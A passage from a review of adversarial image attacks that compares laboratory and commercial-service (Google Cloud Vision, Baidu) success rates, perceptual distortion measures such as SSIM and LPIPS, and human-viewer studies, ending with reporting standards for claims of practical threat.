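These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the companies may have replaced their models since and the nine attacks include none of the later ones designed to transfer, such as MI-FGSM. The results are stronger evidence that laboratory findings can fail on a service than of which attack would work best on one today. Mao and colleagues used a corrected version of the DeepSec code with fixed settings, and they warn that other settings could change how the attacks compare. They also discourage readers from ranking the services, because the study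 covers few classes and uses hand-made lists.

### Newer attacks on Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues tested newer attacks on Google's service, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. They sent 100 randomly chosen adversarial images per attack and counted a success whenever the top label differed from the one for the original image. This rule avoids lists of labels and sets the error on clean images to zero, but it would also count a change from "dog" to the name of the breed as a success.

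The table compares these results with the average success on four undefended laboratory models (DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception v3 and a ViT). AA pushes the surrogate's features towards those of another image, and IAA adjusts the surrogate's activation functions and skip connections. GAP, BIA and GAPF each use a trained generator network.

| Attack | Four laboratory models | Google Cloud Vision |
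|---|---|---|
| AA | 48.9% | 67% |
| PGD | 54.3% | 55% |
| Admix | 62.5% | 67% |
| GAP | 67.4% | 80% |
| DI | 76.2% | 65% |
| IAA | 83.2% | 79% |
| BIA | 83.4% | 88% |
| GAPF | 92.7% | 94% |

DI's success rate is 27 points higher than AA's in the laboratory but 2 points lower on Google. Across all 25 rows of the full results (RFA appears twice, with different surrogates), the rank correlation between laboratory and Google success rates is 0.56, or 0.47 without the five generator attacks. A high laboratory rate is therefore some evidence that an attack will succeed on the service, but not enough to choose between similar attacks.

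Part of the disagreement is sampling error. With 100 pictures, a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and 16 of the 25 rows lie between 59% and 68%, so the test can't rank those 16. It does support the lead of the generator attacks, which took the top four places, and GAPF's 39-point lead over PGD is far too large to be due to chance.

PGD's 55% is harder to interpret because PGD fooled Inception v3, whose design and training data are much closer to the surrogate's, on only 43.6% of pictures. The loose definition of success may account for some of the difference. A test with random noise of the same size would help settle this.

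Commercial services may be hard to attack because they can differ from an ImageNet surrogate in data source, architecture and class balance. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks transferred much less well when the surrogate and victim differed in any of the three.

Papers that propose attacks often include a smaller test on a service, each with its own definition of success:

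- *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 pictures on Baidu's service and reported a lead of at least 5% over the baselines. If that means percentage points, it could be as few as three pictures.
- *DP-TRAE* (2025) reported 92% success on 50 pictures, also on Baidu, where the attack had to mislead the top three labels. The 95% interval runs from about 81% to 97%, and the attack also used queries.
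- *Everywhere Attack* (2025) used 100 pictures on Google's service for targeted attacks and counted a success if the target appeared anywhere in the returned list. It found the service much harder to fool than laboratory models.

These tests show that an attack can work outside the laboratory, but they are too small and too different from one another to support a ranking of attacks.

### What a norm misses

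Suppose every pixel in a flat grey patch has the value 120. One attacker raises them all to 136. Another raises half of them to 136 and lowers the other half to 104, in a checkerboard. The two perturbations have the same size under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but the first makes the patch slightly brighter and the second gives it a texture. A norm depends only on the sizes of the changes, not on where they are or what surrounds them.

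The structural similarity index (SSIM), one of five measures that Zhao and colleagues used, takes the surroundings into account. It compares small patches of the original picture $x$ and the altered picture $x'$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. With the usual constants, the brighter patch scores 0.99 and the checkerboard 0.19. On a strongly textured patch, with a standard deviation of 50, the same checkerboard would score about 0.95 if it were unrelated to the texture.

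LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs two pictures through a neural network, here AlexNet, and measures how much the network's internal features differ at several layers. Identical pictures score 0, and higher scores mean a larger difference. Because AlexNet is an image classifier, LPIPS may penalise an attack for disturbing features that people hardly notice.

SSIM and LPIPS both change quickly with the perturbation budget. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered average SSIM from 0.85 to 0.63 and raised average LPIPS from 0.09 to 0.24. The paper also warns that a low LPIPS score does not prove that people can't see the change.

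### Different distortion at the same budget

Zhao and colleagues found that almost all the transfer attacks distorted pictures more than PGD did at the same ℓ∞ budget. They concluded that stealth may conflict with transfer. The table also lists each attack's average success on the same four laboratory models as before.

| Attack | Budget | Average success | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
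|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16/255 | 54.3% | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| MI-FGSM | 16/255 | 62.8% | 0.576 | 0.290 |
| DI | 16/255 | 76.2% | 0.713 | 0.176 |
| BIA | 16/255 | 83.4% | 0.537 | 0.400 |
| BIA | 8/255 | 53.7% | 0.751 | 0.161 |
| GAPF | 16/255 | 92.7% | 0.641 | 0.250 |
| GAPF | 8/255 | 65.6% | 0.810 | 0.095 |

An attack that beats another at the same budget may not beat it at the same distortion. When both have a budget of 16/255, BIA's success rate is 29 points higher than PGD's. At 8/255, BIA distorts pictures about as much as PGD does at 16/255, according to SSIM and LPIPS, and its lead disappears. GAPF at 8/255 still succeeds more often than PGD at 16/255, and it distorts the pictures less.

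DI is an exception to the trade-off because it transfers much better than PGD with almost the same SSIM and LPIPS. It also beats MI-FGSM on all three measures, so its better transfer does not come from more visible changes.

The measures sometimes disagree. RFA with a surrogate trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks had the best SSIM of any attack, 0.751, but its LPIPS of 0.226 was worse than PGD's. On FID, a third measure, which compares the whole set of altered pictures with the originals, BIA scored 123 even at 8/255, while PGD at 16/255 scored 34 (lower is closer). Authors who report only one measure can therefore choose the one that favours their attack.

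### Small studies with human viewers

Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students which of two adversarial images looked better, using 3,000 pairs made from ten original pictures. The students rated the generator attacks worst, which agrees with most of the automatic measures. However, the students already knew about adversarial examples, and ten original pictures is a small sample.

The meaning of a result depends on what viewers were asked. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that process both images and text, all with a budget of 16/255. Ten people each saw ten pictures per attack and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. They selected 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% each from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. This is good evidence that attacks with equal budgets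 can look very different. The selection rates don't show how many pictures would pass unnoticed, because the instructions forced an average rate of 50%. In a separate test that mixed M-Attack-V2 pictures with unaltered ones, viewers identified 42% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures as altered.

People may notice perturbations even at the smaller budgets common in white-box tests. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations but detected larger ones with some consistency. The largest attack budget in their experiments was 8/255, half the usual budget for transfer attacks.

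### SCOOTER

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, ran a much larger study, with results from 346 people, on attacks that have no norm limit on pixel changes and may recolour or partly redraw a picture. They computed the examples on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Both the attacks and the model therefore differ from those in most of the comparisons above.

Participants first had to pass tests of colour vision and comprehension. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), seeing them one at a time and without the original for comparison. Six more pictures served as attention checks.

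Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test rather than an ordinary significance test, because failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists. An attack passes only if there is good evidence that the average ratings of its pictures and the real ones differ by no more than 0.2 points.

SemAdv, cAdv and NCF change colours, while the other three attacks use diffusion models, a kind of image generator.

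| Attack | Success on the defended ResNet-50 | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the test, and the smallest gap was more than five times the permitted difference. The most successful attack in this table is also the most visible, and the least successful is the least visible, although Fazlija and colleagues suggest that success and invisibility are uncorrelated. Six attacks are too few to establish or rule out a trade-off between the two.

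Automatic measures agreed poorly with viewers' judgments. A combined score from eight measures ranked NCF first, although people found its changes the easiest to spot. The researchers also compared 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with viewers' ratings of individual pictures. The most consistent measure, TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with those ratings.

This seems to conflict with *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which found a correlation of 0.94 between human judgement and LPIPS with AlexNet. One likely reason is that participants in that study decided whether two images were the same or different. LPIPS also compares two images, so it suits that task better than the task of judging whether a single picture looks real.

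Fazlija and colleagues also tested the altered pictures on four undefended models, including an ordinary ResNet-50. The number of models a picture fooled was almost unrelated to its human rating, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08 depending on the attack. The ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 66% of NCF's pictures correctly but only 27% of ACA's, even though all of these pictures had fooled the defended model.

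The ratings do not apply to bounded attacks on undefended models. Attacking a defended model probably requires larger changes, and a norm limit rules out the strong recolouring that made NCF's changes noticeable. PGD at 8/255 on an ordinary ResNet-50 could be far less visible than any of the six rated attacks. The method still applies, as does the warning that neither a high success rate nor a good automatic score is enough to call an attack imperceptible.

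### Claims about practical threat

If a paper claims that its attack is a greater threat in practice, it should report:

- which service the researchers tested, when, and with how many pictures
- how they turned the returned labels into successes, and how often unaltered pictures counted as errors under the same rule
- how often random noise of the same size succeeded
- whether they saved the pictures as ordinary files before uploading them
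- how visible the changes were to people who had no part in the work, ideally with the attacks compared at equal visibility.

A claim about optimisation alone does not require tests on commercial services or with human viewers. An attack that finds smaller ℓ2 perturbations than DDN under equal conditions is better at minimising ℓ2 distance, whether or not anyone can see the difference. But that result alone does not support calling the attack "harder to notice" or "more dangerous to deployed systems".
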